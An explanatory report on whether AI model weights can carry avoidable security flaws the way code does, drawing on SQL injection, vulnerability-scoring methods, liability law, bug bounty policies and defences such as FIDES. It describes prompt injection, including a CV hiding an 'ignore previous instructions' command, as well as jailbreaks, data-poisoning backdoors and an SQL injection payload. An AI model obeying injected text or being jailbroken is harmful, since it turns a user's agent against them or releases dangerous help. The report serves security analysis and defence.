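# Can model weights have avoidable vulnerabilities in the way shipped code does?

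## What makes a software flaw avoidable, and how weights differ from code

An avoidable vulnerability is a security flaw that the developer could have removed or made rarer through a choice available at the time, at a cost below the harm prevented. Security agencies in the United States and the United Kingdom use the idea, under blunter names, to identify flaws that should never reach a customer, and some lawyers want liability to depend on whether a flaw was avoidable. The idea was developed for code, which people write line by line. People disagree about whether it also applies to an AI model's weights, the numbers that training sets and that determine how the model turns an input into an output.

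In this report, a vulnerability is a condition or behaviour of a system that lets someone violate a security policy, such as the rule that bank customers may see only their own accounts. *Software Torts and Software Contracts* (Musser, 2025) defines a bug as any error that makes software behave in an unexpected or unwanted way, a vulnerability as a bug that an attacker can use against the data on a system, and an exploit as the code or procedure for doing so. The same bug can be harmless in one installation and dangerous in another, and some bugs become vulnerabilities only when somebody works out an exploit.

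### SQL injection

The textbook case of an avoidable vulnerability is SQL injection. SQL is the language in which programs send commands to a database. Suppose a bank's website takes a name that the customer types and shows the matching balance. A careless programmer builds the command by pasting the typed text into it:

```
"SELECT balance FROM accounts WHERE name = '" + typed + "'"
```

A customer who types `Smith` gets Smith's balance. An attacker types `x' OR '1'='1` instead, and the database receives this:

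```
SELECT balance FROM accounts WHERE name = 'x' OR '1'='1'
```

The quotation mark after the x closes the name early, so the rest of the typed text becomes part of the command. Since 1 equals 1 in every row, the database returns every balance in the table. The database worked correctly, but the program was at fault because it let a stranger write part of the command.

The remedy is to send the command and the data separately. The programmer writes

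```
SELECT balance FROM accounts WHERE name = ?
```

and supplies the typed text afterwards, as the value for the question mark. By then the structure of the command is settled and nothing in the value can change it. Faced with the attack above, the database searches for a customer whose name is, character for character, `x' OR '1'='1`, and finds nobody. Programmers call this a parameterised query or a prepared statement. According to OWASP's *SQL Injection Prevention Cheat Sheet*, a guide from a foundation devoted to software security, the separation of code from data holds whatever the user supplies. This is a claim about all inputs, including attacks that nobody has yet thought of, and a programmer can check it by reading the line. No attack needs trying.

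The guarantee does not extend to table or column names, because a question mark can stand for a value but not for a name. For those, OWASP recommends that the program pick from a fixed list. Older defences are weaker. One searches the user's text for dangerous characters and neutralises them, which OWASP strongly discourages because it isn't guaranteed to stop every injection. In a March 2024 alert, *Malicious Cyber Actors Use SQL Injection Vulnerabilities to Compromise Systems*, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI likewise said that cleaning the input may block some attacks but that attackers often get round it. The difference between a filter that stops many attacks and a structure that rules out the whole class matters a good deal for weights.

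The alert followed a campaign in which attackers used SQL injection against a file transfer product and affected thousands of organisations. MySQL, a widely used database, had introduced the remedy, prepared statements, twenty years earlier, in 2004. CISA and the FBI blamed inattention by developers and told executives that a simple code review would reveal the flaw. SQL injection nevertheless remains common. It came second in MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2025), a ranking of types of flaw, up from third a year earlier. So a flaw's frequency across the industry is poor evidence that developers could not have prevented it.

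### Two tests of avoidability

The blunter name is "unforgivable", and it comes from Christey (2007), in *Unforgivable Vulnerabilities*. Steve Christey worked at MITRE, the non-profit organisation that maintains CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures), the public register that gives each known flaw in a product its own number. Having watched the register pass 25,000 entries, he proposed five criteria:

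- **Precedence.** Many other developers have made the same mistake, well-known companies among them.
- **Documentation.** Books, articles and papers describe the problem, so that a developer who cared could learn about it quickly and often for free.
- **Obviousness.** Anyone who considers possible attacks sees the issue at once.
- **Attack simplicity.** The attack uses the most common trick for flaws of its type.
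- **Found in five.** Five minutes of limited testing or code review would turn the flaw up.

A flaw is unforgivable if it meets the first two criteria and at least two of the others. Christey's list of thirteen examples includes SQL injection through a single quotation mark in a login field, the standard trick, which a tester can try in seconds.

Christey thinks a flaw that meets all five criteria suggests that the developer lacked awareness of security (the first two criteria) and did little security testing (the other three). Whether a flaw is forgivable also depends on what was common knowledge when the product shipped. Format string flaws, in which a program treats a user's text as formatting instructions, were rare in 2001 and well known by 2007. Even one that a tester could have found in five minutes would have been forgivable in 2001, but not in 2007.

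The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) adopted Christey's term "unforgivable" in January 2025 but defined it differently. NCSC's *A method to assess 'forgivable' vs 'unforgivable' vulnerabilities* judges a flaw by how easy it would have been to mitigate. The agency identified eleven general mitigations for MITRE's 2023 list of the 25 most dangerous weaknesses. It scored each mitigation from 1 (easy or cheap) to 3 (hard or expensive) on cost, on how widely developers know and understand it, and on technical feasibility. A total of 3 or 4 counts as easy, 5 or 6 as medium, and 7 to 9 as hard. A flaw is unforgivable if an easy mitigation would have dealt with it.

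| Mitigation | Cost | Knowledge | Feasibility | Total | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input validation (checking that input has the expected form) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | Easy |
| Sandbox (running the program inside strict limits) | 1 | 2 | 2 | 5 | Medium |
| Libraries or frameworks (using vetted components) | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 | Medium |
| Language selection (writing in a language that prevents memory errors) | 3 | 2 | 3 | 8 | Hard |

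Input validation costs very little, every developer has heard of it, and ready-made tools exist for almost every programming language, so it scores 1 + 1 + 1 = 3. Output encoding is the only other mitigation of the eleven that comes out as easy. Language selection, at the other end, scores 8, which shows that a known fix is not enough to make a flaw unforgivable. Engineers have known for years that languages such as Rust prevent whole families of memory errors that C and C++ allow, but changing languages is expensive, and a large product such as the Chrome browser already contains millions of lines of C++.

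Language selection is the only mitigation NCSC lists for "use after free", a memory error, so the error is forgivable by this method. Yet NCSC's own table counts 44 such flaws in CISA's catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers have exploited, against 6 for SQL injection. The scores measure how easily the developer could have prevented a flaw, not how much damage it does, and NCSC names severity as a factor for future work. They also assume that the developer builds the mitigation in from the start, since adding it to a finished product costs far more.

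The agency's worked example is a SQL injection flaw, and it shows how the two tests can give different results. NCSC's analysts compared the vulnerable version of a product with the repaired one and found three changes. The vendor had replaced the pasted-together query with a safer SQL library (medium), removed a function (medium), and cleared certain variables before use (input validation, hence easy). The flaw had been difficult to find, which would count in the developer's favour under Christey's criteria, but NCSC declared it unforgivable because one of its root causes had an easy remedy. This result is somewhat awkward because the verdict depends on clearing the variables, while the safer library, which is closest to what CISA and the FBI recommend, scores only medium.

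Neither test requires flawless software. NCSC cites surveys from 1986 to 2019 that put defect density between 0.5 and 1 per thousand lines of code, and it assumes every product will contain some defects. Musser argues that because all software has undiscovered vulnerabilities, the existence of one is rarely a clear sign of legal fault. Residual risk is the risk that remains after a developer has taken every measure worth its cost.

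### What weights are and where they come from

A model is a mathematical function. *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) gives y = 3x + 1 as an example of the simplest kind. A programmer would write the 3 and the 1 into the code, whereas training derives them from examples.

Call the two numbers weights and start them both at zero. Take the example x = 1, y = 4. The model outputs 0, misses by 4, and so has a squared error of 16. Calculus gives the slope of that error with respect to each weight, that is, how fast the error changes as the weight changes. The training program then moves each weight a little way downhill:

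new weight = old weight − (step size × slope)

Here the slope is −8 for both weights. With a step size of 0.1, each weight rises from 0 to 0.8, the output becomes 1.6, and the squared error drops to 5.76. After many small steps over the examples (1, 4), (2, 7) and (3, 10), the weights settle at 3 and 1 without anyone typing in those values.

A large language model is made in a broadly similar way, with billions of weights arranged in a long series of grids. Software converts text into numbers and multiplies them through the grids to produce a probability for each word that might come next. In the first stage, pre-training, the examples are vast amounts of text, mostly from the internet, and the error is large when the model assigned a low probability to the word that followed. Developers then adjust the weights by training on narrower sets of examples (fine-tuning) and by reinforcement learning,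 which strengthens the tendencies behind outputs that score well on some measure. The result is a file of numbers. Ordinary code loads the file, feeds it text and acts on the output, and this code can contain SQL injection vulnerabilities like any other code.

### Three differences from code

In code with a SQL injection flaw, a reviewer can point to the line where the program pastes the user's text into the command, but weights have no such line. If someone had mistyped the small model's third example as (3, 13) instead of (3, 10), training would have settled on y = 4.5x − 1. Both weights would have changed, but a person who saw only 4.5 and −1 couldn't tell that anything had gone wrong, let alone which example was wrong. The mistake is in the data, so correcting it means fixing the example and training again. That is trivial with three examples, but when the data is much of the internet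 and each example slightly changes billions of weights, tracing a bad output to its cause is a research problem.

A flaw in a model's weights may also cause failures on some attempts and not others. A language model produces probabilities, and the software around it usually draws the next word at random in proportion to them, so the model can refuse a request nine times and answer it the tenth. Small changes in wording also shift the odds. Testers therefore report an attack success rate, the share of attempts or test cases in which the model fails. A parameterised query reduces the success rate of injection through a value to zero, whereas a change in training more often lowers an attack's success rate than eliminates it.

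The benefit of a lower failure rate depends on how many times an attacker can try. If a model fails on 1% of attempts, each independent of the others, an attacker who makes 100 attempts succeeds at least once with probability 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. If better training cuts the failure rate to 0.1%, that probability falls to about 10%, but it returns to about 63% if the attacker makes 1,000 attempts. A tenfold improvement therefore helps a lot against casual misuse but rather little against a persistent attacker who automates the attempts.

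Chance can affect code too, though, so it doesn't separate code from weights. Musser points out that the definition of software doesn't require it to be deterministic, and ordinary programs have race conditions, which are flaws that appear only when two operations happen to coincide. Christey put one kind of race condition on his list of unforgivable flaws. It may appear only once in a thousand runs, but a reviewer can still find the lines that allow it, and a programmer can rewrite them.

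Code and weights also differ in what the developer chose. A programmer doesn't choose to have an SQL injection flaw, but does choose the line that causes it, and anybody who knows SQL can work out the attack by reading the program. The developer of a model chooses the data, the training objective, the tests and when to release it. The model's behaviour results from the combination of these choices, and nobody can reliably deduce it from them in advance. Ramakrishnan similarly describes a traditional program as the product of many conscious design choices and a modern model as largely opaque. Reading a program can therefore be enough to show that a flaw was avoidable. For weights, that claim rests on experiments, because finding out whether other data would have prevented a failure generally means training another model on that data and counting its failures.

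All this affects the two tests unequally. Christey's criteria are easy to apply to models. A prompt that defeated earlier models, that many articles describe, and that any user can paste in within five minutes would meet all five. But the criteria measure how easy a flaw is to find. In code, a flaw that is easy to find is usually easy to fix, because whoever spots the pasted-together query can replace it. That may not hold for a model, where thousands of people can know about a weakness that nobody knows how to remove.

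NCSC's scoring looks like the better starting point, since it begins with the remedy. What it lacks is any measure of how much a remedy achieves. That does little harm when the remedy closes the class of flaw, but with weights the size of the improvement is half the question. The definition of an avoidable vulnerability supplies the missing term. Suppose a measure costs C and lowers the failure rate from p to q, over n uses, with an average harm of h per failure. The failures it would have prevented were avoidable if

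C < n × (p − q) × h

Suppose extra filtering of the training data would have cut a failure from 0.2% of uses to 0.05%. Over a million uses, with an average harm of £10 per failure, it would have prevented 1,500 failures and £15,000 of harm. If the filtering cost £5,000, the developer should have done it, and three quarters of the failures were avoidable. The other 500 count as residual risk unless some further measure was also worth its cost. Each person harmed can say there was a 75% chance that the filtering would have spared them, but not that it certainly would have.

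### The terms of liability

Lawyers have terms for much of this. *Negligence* is failure to take the care that a reasonable person would have taken in the same position. *Strict liability* does not depend on whether the maker was careless. *Tort Liability for Software Developers* (2009) explains that, under the version for products, a firm is liable for physical damage caused by a defective product even if it took every care in designing and making it. A *design defect* is a danger that every copy of a product shares because of its design, while a *manufacturing defect* is a departure from the design, typically in a single item, such as a weak seam in one tyre from a batch. A *reasonable alternative design* is a feasible design that would have reduced the danger at acceptable cost.

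In the bank's website, the pasted-together query is a design defect, present in every copy, and the parameterised query is the reasonable alternative design. Musser explains that in a products liability claim, a court would examine the code itself and whether such an alternative existed, whereas in a negligence claim it would examine how the developer reviewed and tested its work. A careful team that overlooked one query might therefore be liable under products liability but not for negligence.

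Weights fit less well. Every user of a given model gets the same numbers, so a flaw in them resembles a design defect more than a faulty tyre, and Ramakrishnan thinks that "manufacturing defect" is probably the wrong label even for an egregious failure. Yet the developer never designed the behaviour in the way an engineer designs a seam. Geistfeld (2026), in *Recovering Strict Products Liability for the Age of AI*, finds a trap here. An influential American restatement of the law defines a malfunction as a departure from what the manufacturer evidently intended. An airbag that opens according to its specification has not malfunctioned, even if a passenger still gets hurt. The safety goals of an AI system, however, tend to take the form "do not crash" or "filter harmful content". Every crash departs from such an intention, so every failure would count as a malfunction no matter how careful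 the developer had been. Geistfeld calls this a "perfection tax" on safety measures. (Whether software is a product at all is something American courts have yet to settle.)

### Three positions

One view is that weights have no avoidable flaws, or almost none. *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models*, from NVIDIA, whose chips train many of these models, attributes the weaknesses to the software around the weights, with deliberately poisoned training data as the one exception. On this view, a model manipulated by a clever prompt is like the database in the bank example. It functioned as it normally does, and the application should have controlled its inputs and outputs.

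The opposing answer is that weights can have avoidable vulnerabilities. On this view, a failure was avoidable if different data, a different objective or a further test, known and practical at the time, would have made it measurably rarer. Showing this doesn't require locating the flaw in the weights or proving that the better choice would have eliminated the failures. The evidence is a comparison between two training runs, whereas in code it would be the faulty line. The disagreement with NVIDIA's view is partly about whether to call a tendency to fail some fraction of the time a flaw in a product or just a property of such products. Musser leaves a similar question open, which is whether a few pieces of tape that make a self-driving car misread a stop sign count as an exploit when they bypass no security barrier. But the disagreement is also partly factual. If developers who made different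 choices ended up with models that fail at very different rates, it is hard to argue that the failures are a property of models in general.

A third camp would drop the test of avoidability. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a campaign group, wants developers of the most powerful systems to be strictly liable when those systems cause catastrophic harm. It argues that victims cannot prove negligence or a defect because information about design, training and safety choices is held inside a few companies. Geistfeld also would not ask what the developer could have done. He would ask whether a safeguard performed more dangerously than consumers would expect after an adequate warning, which would leave some harms uncompensated. This camp and those who want to keep the test of avoidability disagree mostly about evidence. The formula above requires p, q and C, and usually only the developer is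 in a position to know them.

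## The case that the flaw lies in the application, not the weights

### NVIDIA's argument

A CVE number lets everyone who runs a product recognise a known flaw, judge its urgency and install the repair. NVIDIA thinks a number attached to a set of weights would rarely help anyone do this. It sorts the flaws people have proposed to register against models into three categories.

One category is flaws in the software that loads or serves the model. An attacker can hide a program inside a model file so that it runs when a framework opens the file. Converting the file to a safer format removes the danger, so the flaw is in the format or the framework. Another category is supply chain problems, such as tampered weights or training data in which someone has planted harmful examples (data poisoning). NVIDIA would deal with most of these by checking where files and data came from. The last category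 is what NVIDIA calls statistical behaviours. These include bias, memorization (storing training text closely enough that someone can extract it) and susceptibility to adversarial inputs (inputs built to make a model err or break its rules). NVIDIA regards these behaviours as inherent in models and leaves it to application designers to allow for them.

The dispute is mostly about the statistical behaviours. NVIDIA asks of any proposed CVE whether the model failed at its intended function, turning inputs into outputs, in a way that violates a security property. It also asks whether the problem is specific to this model, so that a CVE number would help users find and fix it, or restates an attack that works on all models. NVIDIA thinks a proposed CVE almost never passes either test. When a user gets a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse (a jailbreak), the model has applied its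 weights as trained, and the application has failed to detect or limit the query. When an attacker copies a model by querying it many times, the fault lies with a service that allowed unlimited queries or returned too much detail.

NVIDIA compares such a model to the database in a blind SQL injection, where the attacker extracts the data one bit at a time.

NVIDIA allows one exception, for models whose training data was deliberately poisoned to implant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. A CVE might be useful in that case because the compromised weights are a specific file that people can identify and avoid, though NVIDIA thinks supply chain checks are often the better tool even then.

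The people who run the register mostly agree. According to the minutes of the CVE Board (2025), its AI working group stressed that most issues arise in applications of models, not in the models themselves. MITRE's catalogue of weakness types has an entry for prompt injection, CWE's *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting*. Prompt injection is text placed in material a model reads that the model then follows as if it were an instruction. By November 2026, 29 CVE records cited this entry, and the latest name applications, including a chat assistant in a monitoring product. An older record, reproduced in GCVE's *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting*, concerns GitLab, a platform for storing and managing code. Attackers could use prompt injection to extract the contents of a private issue, and the record lists the GitLab versions that no longer have the flaw.

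NVIDIA could also have cited the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), which support its position rather well. Under these rules, getting past an inherently imperfect defence should not normally count as a vulnerability unless the defence is fundamentally ineffective or badly implemented. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests looks like an inherently imperfect defence, so a jailbreak would resemble a junk email that gets past a spam filter, which nobody would register as a vulnerability.

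But the CVE Program's rules are broader than NVIDIA's account of them. NVIDIA describes a vulnerability as a product weakness that violates a guarantee of confidentiality, integrity or availability. The CVE Program also counts any conditions or behaviours that allow someone to violate a security policy, even an implicit one, and a model's habit of reciting private text seems to fit. If a supplier decides that its own product has a vulnerability, those who assign CVE numbers should normally accept that. CWE even lists training as a point where prompt injection can enter a product, if the training didn't account for malicious inputs. So the rules don't prevent a developer from registering a flaw in its weights.

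### Why prompt injection is not SQL injection

The NCSC's technical director for platforms research, who signs as David C, made a more technical argument in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* in December 2025. In the article's example, a recruiter's system instructs a language model to score whether a CV meets the requirements, then pastes in each candidate's CV. One candidate has added hidden text telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the CV for interview. If the model complies, it has treated the candidate's data as an instruction.

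This looks just like the bank example, but the fix used there, a parameterised query, isn't available. That fix works because a database handles commands and values differently. A language model receives one stream of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next. The recruiter's instruction and the candidate's CV arrive in the same stream, and nothing in the model's workings marks one as a command and the other as material to be judged.

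Developers can try to add the distinction between instructions and data. They can train the model to prioritize instructions over anything in the data that resembles one, mark where the data begins and ends, or scan for attempted injections. David C thinks these measures are worth having but warns against any product that claims to stop prompt injection. David C is especially wary of blocking known phrases, since an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways. Prompt injection may therefore never be mitigated the way SQL injection was.

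David C would rather treat the model as a confused deputy, the security term for a program that someone can trick into using privileges they don't have themselves. Programmers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but a language model is, in David C's phrase, "inherently confusable". Its designers should therefore assume that attackers will sometimes succeed and limit what they gain. An application that can't tolerate the remaining risk may be a poor use for a language model.

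This supports NVIDIA's conclusion but weakens its analogy. The bank's programmer was at fault for ignoring the database's safe way to pass in a name. A model gives the recruiter's programmer no safe way to do this. But the recruiter's programmer did choose to connect a confusable component to something valuable, and that choice was avoidable even if the confusability wasn't.

But David C's claim about eliminating prompt injection leaves open whether some training choices make it much rarer, and David C recommends techniques that make it harder. A large enough reduction with small enough drawbacks would make the vulnerability avoidable under the definition.

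### Limits around the model

NVIDIA and David C both want the protection placed around the model. David C repeats a rule, taken from an exchange on X, that a model's privileges drop to those of whichever party's information it is processing. Under this rule, a model reading a stranger's email should have no more power over the mailbox than the stranger has.

Researchers have turned this sort of rule into working designs. David C credits Debenedetti and colleagues, at Google and ETH, with one of the first major publications, in 2025. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) shows both the strength of the approach and its drawbacks. It describes FIDES, which they built at Microsoft for agents, models connected to tools such as functions that read email or send messages. In an ordinary agent, the model proposes a tool call, conventional code carries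 it out and adds the result to the conversation, and the model proposes the next call. An instruction hidden in an email therefore enters the conversation that the model uses to choose its next action.

FIDES attaches two labels to each piece of data, one for whether it comes from a trusted source and one for who may read it. Combined data keep the restrictions on every part, so text with any untrusted part is untrusted. If Ann, Bob and Cat may read one document and Bob, Cat and Dan may read another, only Bob and Cat may read a text drawn from both. Before each tool call, conventional code checks the labels against rules the developer has set. One rule blocks a consequential action if untrusted data influenced the choice to take it. Another allows information to go only to people entitled to read it.

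Labels alone would make an agent nearly useless, since a single email from a stranger would taint the whole conversation and the agent could send nothing afterwards. FIDES avoids this by keeping untrusted text away from the model that plans the actions. Suppose a user asks for a summary of the top three emails, sent as a Slack message to a named person. The planning model makes three calls, which in simplified form look like this:

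```
EMAILS  = fetch the top three emails
SUMMARY = ask another model to summarise EMAILS
post SUMMARY to the named person on Slack
```

After the first call, FIDES stores the untrusted text of the emails in memory and shows the planner only a name for it, `EMAILS`. The second call passes the emails to a separate model that has no tools. That model writes the summary, which FIDES also stores under a name. In the third call, the planner sends the summary without having seen it. If an email contains an instruction to forward the mailbox to an attacker, only the model without tools reads it, and that model cannot forward anything.

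Some tasks require the planner to use information from the emails, such as whether one contains a meeting request. In those cases, FIDES limits the separate model's answer to yes or no and shows the planner only that answer. An attacker who controls the email can flip the answer but cannot pass their own text to the planner.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES with GPT-4o on AgentDojo, which combines 97 simulated tasks in office work, travel, banking and Slack with 36 goals that an attacker tries to achieve by injection. In these tests, 152 injections succeeded against an ordinary agent without checks, and none succeeded against FIDES with its checks on. Like the guarantee of a parameterised query, this protection does not depend on recognising the attack, but it does depend on correct labels. The researchers marked as untrusted exactly the fields that AgentDojo's attacks use, whereas a company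 labelling its own data would have to guess which fields an attacker might use.

The price appears in the share of tasks that each agent completed when nobody was attacking it:

| Tasks | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent, with checks | FIDES, with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

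Averaged equally across the four settings, task completion falls from 84% for the unprotected agent to 50% for FIDES. Some of this loss occurred because GPT-4o handled the named variables poorly. With o1, a stronger OpenAI model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks instead of 41%, and today's models would presumably do better still. But many of the banking tasks tell the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the rules exist to prevent. No planner, however capable, could complete those tasks without looser rules.

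*The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) surveys several such designs that isolate the planner or track information flow, and *SPA* (2026) extends the tracking across a user's successive requests.

These limits take much of the responsibility off the weights when the risk is that an agent might email secrets to a stranger. The recruiter's system is harder to protect this way. FIDES could confine the damage from a booby-trapped CV to one yes-or-no answer, so that the candidate couldn't extract other people's applications, but that answer is all the candidate wanted to influence. A rule that kept untrusted text from influencing the decision would also keep out the CV itself. Costa and colleagues acknowledge that, more generally, an attacker can still manipulate the separate model, for example into producing an empty summary, and they exclude attacks that only altered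 text from their count of successful injections. Once the limits are in place, the candidate's chance of success depends on how easily the model is fooled, and that depends at least partly on the weights.

These limits do not stop jailbreaks at all. FIDES is designed to protect the user from others, so it treats the user as trustworthy. But someone who asks a model for help with a weapon is the user, and the harm is in the model's reply. An application can filter the model's inputs and outputs, but filters are also imperfect and can be evaded by the same rewording that worries David C.

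### What vendors will pay for

Bug bounties, which companies pay to outsiders who report flaws, provide some evidence of what developers regard as a vulnerability. Piao, Li and Woods (*Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, 2025) examined the disclosure policies of 264 companies that sell AI products. Of these companies, 36% had no public channel for reporting flaws, and only 18% mentioned AI-specific problems. The researchers found 140 mentions of AI-specific vulnerabilities in the policies that did, and recorded whether the company accepted reports of each.

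| Type of report | Accepted | Refused | Share accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model extraction (copying a model through its outputs) | 9 | 1 | 90% |
| Data poisoning | 6 | 1 | 86% |
| Inference attacks (learning what was in the training data) | 4 | 1 | 80% |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 | 71% |
| Jailbreaks | 3 | 8 | 27% |
| Hallucination (false statements made up by the model) | 1 | 6 | 14% |

Vendors' treatment of jailbreaks fits NVIDIA's view, and some of their reasons resemble NVIDIA's. Seven vendors excluded certain reports because they described behaviour expected of a model. OpenAI said such problems often "cannot be fixed directly", and Google said that fully mitigating jailbreaks may be infeasible. But Google also said that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session, and eight vendors cited a lack of demonstrable impact. These last two reasons concern harm and would apply even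 if the flaw were easy to fix.

The rest of the table fits less well. NVIDIA classes inference attacks as normal model behaviour, yet four of the five policies that mention them accept reports of them. NVIDIA also describes model extraction as an attack on any model with generous access, yet nine out of ten policies accept reports of it, probably because the vendor's own property is at stake, as Piao and colleagues suggest. The numbers are too small for the exact percentages to mean much, but they suggest that vendors decide which reports to accept based on who gets hurt and whether they can act on the report, rather than on whether the flaw is in the weights.

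OpenAI's newer programme supports the same conclusion. In March 2026 OpenAI (2026) opened a bounty for safety problems that might not qualify as security vulnerabilities. It accepts prompt injections by third parties that hijack a user's agent or leak the user's data, if the attack works at least half the time. Jailbreaks are out of scope, but OpenAI runs private campaigns for particular dangers. The July 2025 campaign, OpenAI's *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025), invited researchers to find a single prompt that would get ChatGPT's agent to answer ten forbidden questions on biology and chemistry. OpenAI would have little reason to pay for a jailbreak if it believed that jailbreaks were simply how models behave.

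The 50% threshold is convenient for sorting reports but would be a poor measure of danger, since an attacker whose first attempt fails can usually try again.

Google has moved towards judging reports by their results. Its earlier *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* accepted prompt injections that changed a victim's account or affected decisions about other users, and excluded jailbreaks in the user's own session. The programme it launched in October 2025 excludes prompt injections, jailbreaks and alignment issues by name, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*. It does cover attacks that alter a victim's data, leak sensitive information or steal a model's parameters. A prompt injection that deleted a victim's emails would presumably qualify because of the deletion. Google says a reward programme is the wrong format for content problems,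 and still asks people to report them through the product. The exclusion is a decision about how to spend a bounty budget, so it is little evidence of whether better training would have prevented the problem.

### Shared flaws and bare weights

NVIDIA's second question, whether a problem is peculiar to one model, makes sense for a register, because a thousand entries saying that a thousand models can be jailbroken would help nobody. But it fails as a test of avoidability, because a whole industry can make the same avoidable mistake, as it did with SQL injection. David C recalls that these attacks peaked around 2010, when many websites used SQL but few had addressed the problem, and that better defaults followed a decade of breaches. (David C also writes that SQL injection is now rare on websites, which is hard to reconcile with its second place in MITRE's 2025 ranking.) Under Christey's criteria,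 other websites' mistakes counted against a developer because they served as a warning.

NVIDIA might reply that each of those websites could have rewritten its query, whereas no developer can make a model immune to adversarial inputs. That is a fair reply, but it shifts the argument to whether the developer could have fixed the problem, and a fix can be partial. Two models can both be open to jailbreaks while one fails a hundred times as often as the other. NVIDIA gives no failure rates, so we can't tell from its argument whether such differences exist or what causes them.

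Some of NVIDIA's own remedies are also training methods. It attributes the leaking of training data partly to overfitting, where a model fits its training examples so closely that it learns their accidental details. It recommends applying differential privacy "at the system level", but in machine learning differential privacy usually means adding noise during training so that no single record has much effect on the weights. A company that buys a finished model can restrict queries to it but can't change how it was trained.

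NVIDIA's exception for poisoning has a similar problem. NVIDIA makes the exception because a backdoor is reproducible and specific to one set of weights, but a developer could cause the same behaviour by carelessly including training examples that had the same effect as an attacker's. It would be odd to call the attacker's backdoor a flaw in the model but treat the accidental one as a property of models in general.

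Locating the flaw elsewhere also raises a practical problem, because someone has to accept responsibility for it. *Position* (2024), a paper on the gap between established disclosure practice and AI security, lists getting the right party to take ownership of a vulnerability as one of the harder unsolved problems. The builder of an application can blame the model for following a stranger's instructions, and the model's developer can blame the application for letting the stranger's text in.

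With downloadable weights, there may be no application to blame. Access controls, query monitoring and output filters need someone to operate them, and a person who runs a model on their own computer may have only a program that loads the file and prints the output. NVIDIA itself promotes such models, and in July 2026 *AI security experts call for stronger deployment controls* (Tarre, 2026) reported that the company had launched an alliance favouring open models. The article also reported that many security specialists see the main weaknesses in how organisations deploy and control AI systems, whether or not the underlying models are open. That view is reasonable for a business that downloads a model and builds a service on it, since the business is the application's developer and can add these controls.

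This argument fails when the attacker is the person running the model, because they also control the application. The developer then has to prevent misuse before release. Even that may achieve little, because a determined user can retrain the model to drop its refusals. The choices that matter may therefore be what the model learns in the first place and whether to publish it. Memorised personal data is a clearer case. If a model has memorised someone's address and its developer publishes the weights, anyone with a copy can try to extract the address with no application to stop them, so the developer has to prevent this before publication.

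## The case that weights can have avoidable vulnerabilities

### What if weights had CVE numbers?

If a developer has to deal with memorised addresses before publishing a model's weights, the weights themselves begin to look like a product that can be vulnerable. The CERT Coordination Center, a group at Carnegie Mellon University that helps researchers and vendors handle newly found software flaws, has explored this idea. In *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems*, Spring, Galyardt and colleagues (2020) asked what would happen if flaws in machine learning received CVE numbers. They considered this separately for the algorithms that produce weights and for trained model files.

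CERT defined a vulnerability broadly, as any behaviour that lets someone violate a security policy, and the CVE Program now shares that definition. CERT's list of possible causes includes software defects, design decisions, configuration, unexpected interactions between systems and changes in the environment. A product can therefore work exactly as its maker intended and still be vulnerable. For example, stickers on stop signs were no threat to image recognition until cars began to rely on it. Under the CVE Program's current rules, even an insecure default setting should normally count, although the developer chose it and made no coding error. NVIDIA points out that a jailbroken model has applied its weights as trained, but under this definition that doesn't rule out a vulnerability.

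Spring and colleagues distinguish four levels at which a product can be vulnerable:

| Level | Where the flaw lies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Configuration | One installation | An administrator lets every user change a Linux system's program files |
| Implementation | The code of one product | A memory error in TensorFlow, a machine learning library |
| Protocol | The agreed rules by which devices communicate | A flaw in Bluetooth |
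| Algorithm | The mathematical procedure itself | Collisions in MD5 |

A flaw at one level passes down to whatever people build on it. MD5 computes a short fingerprint of a file, which a recipient can use to check that nobody has altered the file. But an attacker can make two different files with the same fingerprint. Even a perfect implementation of MD5 has this flaw, and the flaw still has a CVE number, CVE-2004-2761.

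The MD5 entry is a precedent for registering a flaw that doesn't come from a faulty line of code. The flaw was inherent in the algorithm, so nobody could remove it from MD5, but developers could keep it out of their products. Anyone who still chose MD5 after practical attacks appeared in 2008 could have chosen a stronger function instead.

### The algorithm and the model file

CERT had already published a warning that an attacker can make a classifier trained by gradient descent misclassify inputs more or less at will. Gradient descent trains a model in small steps meant to reduce its error. Spring and colleagues checked whether this weakness qualified for a CVE number under the rules of the time.

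They first needed a security policy for the attacker to violate. No one expects a classifier to be right every time, so they suggested that its acceptable rates of false alarms and misses might serve as the policy. An attacker violates this policy by feeding the classifier inputs that would otherwise be rare, which pushes its errors above those rates. They admitted that security analysts can find this kind of policy hard to reason about.

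They then asked how many CVE numbers to assign. Computer arithmetic with decimals also has known errors, but programmers know how to use it safely, so each program that fails to do so gets its own CVE. Nobody knew how to use gradient descent securely, so the rules pointed to a single number for the algorithm, as with MD5.

Read literally, then, the rules qualified gradient descent for a CVE. Several of the authors and CERT's analysts still thought it belonged in a catalogue of weakness types instead. No one owns gradient descent, so no one is responsible for fixing it, and some models never receive input from an attacker. Many organisations also require their staff to fix every flaw with a CVE number promptly, which is difficult when the only known remedy is several layers of protection around the model. The flaw scored 10.0 out of 10 on the standard severity formula, because in some system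 an attacker might use it to crash a car. Spring and colleagues suspected that the formula was at fault. They made no final recommendation.

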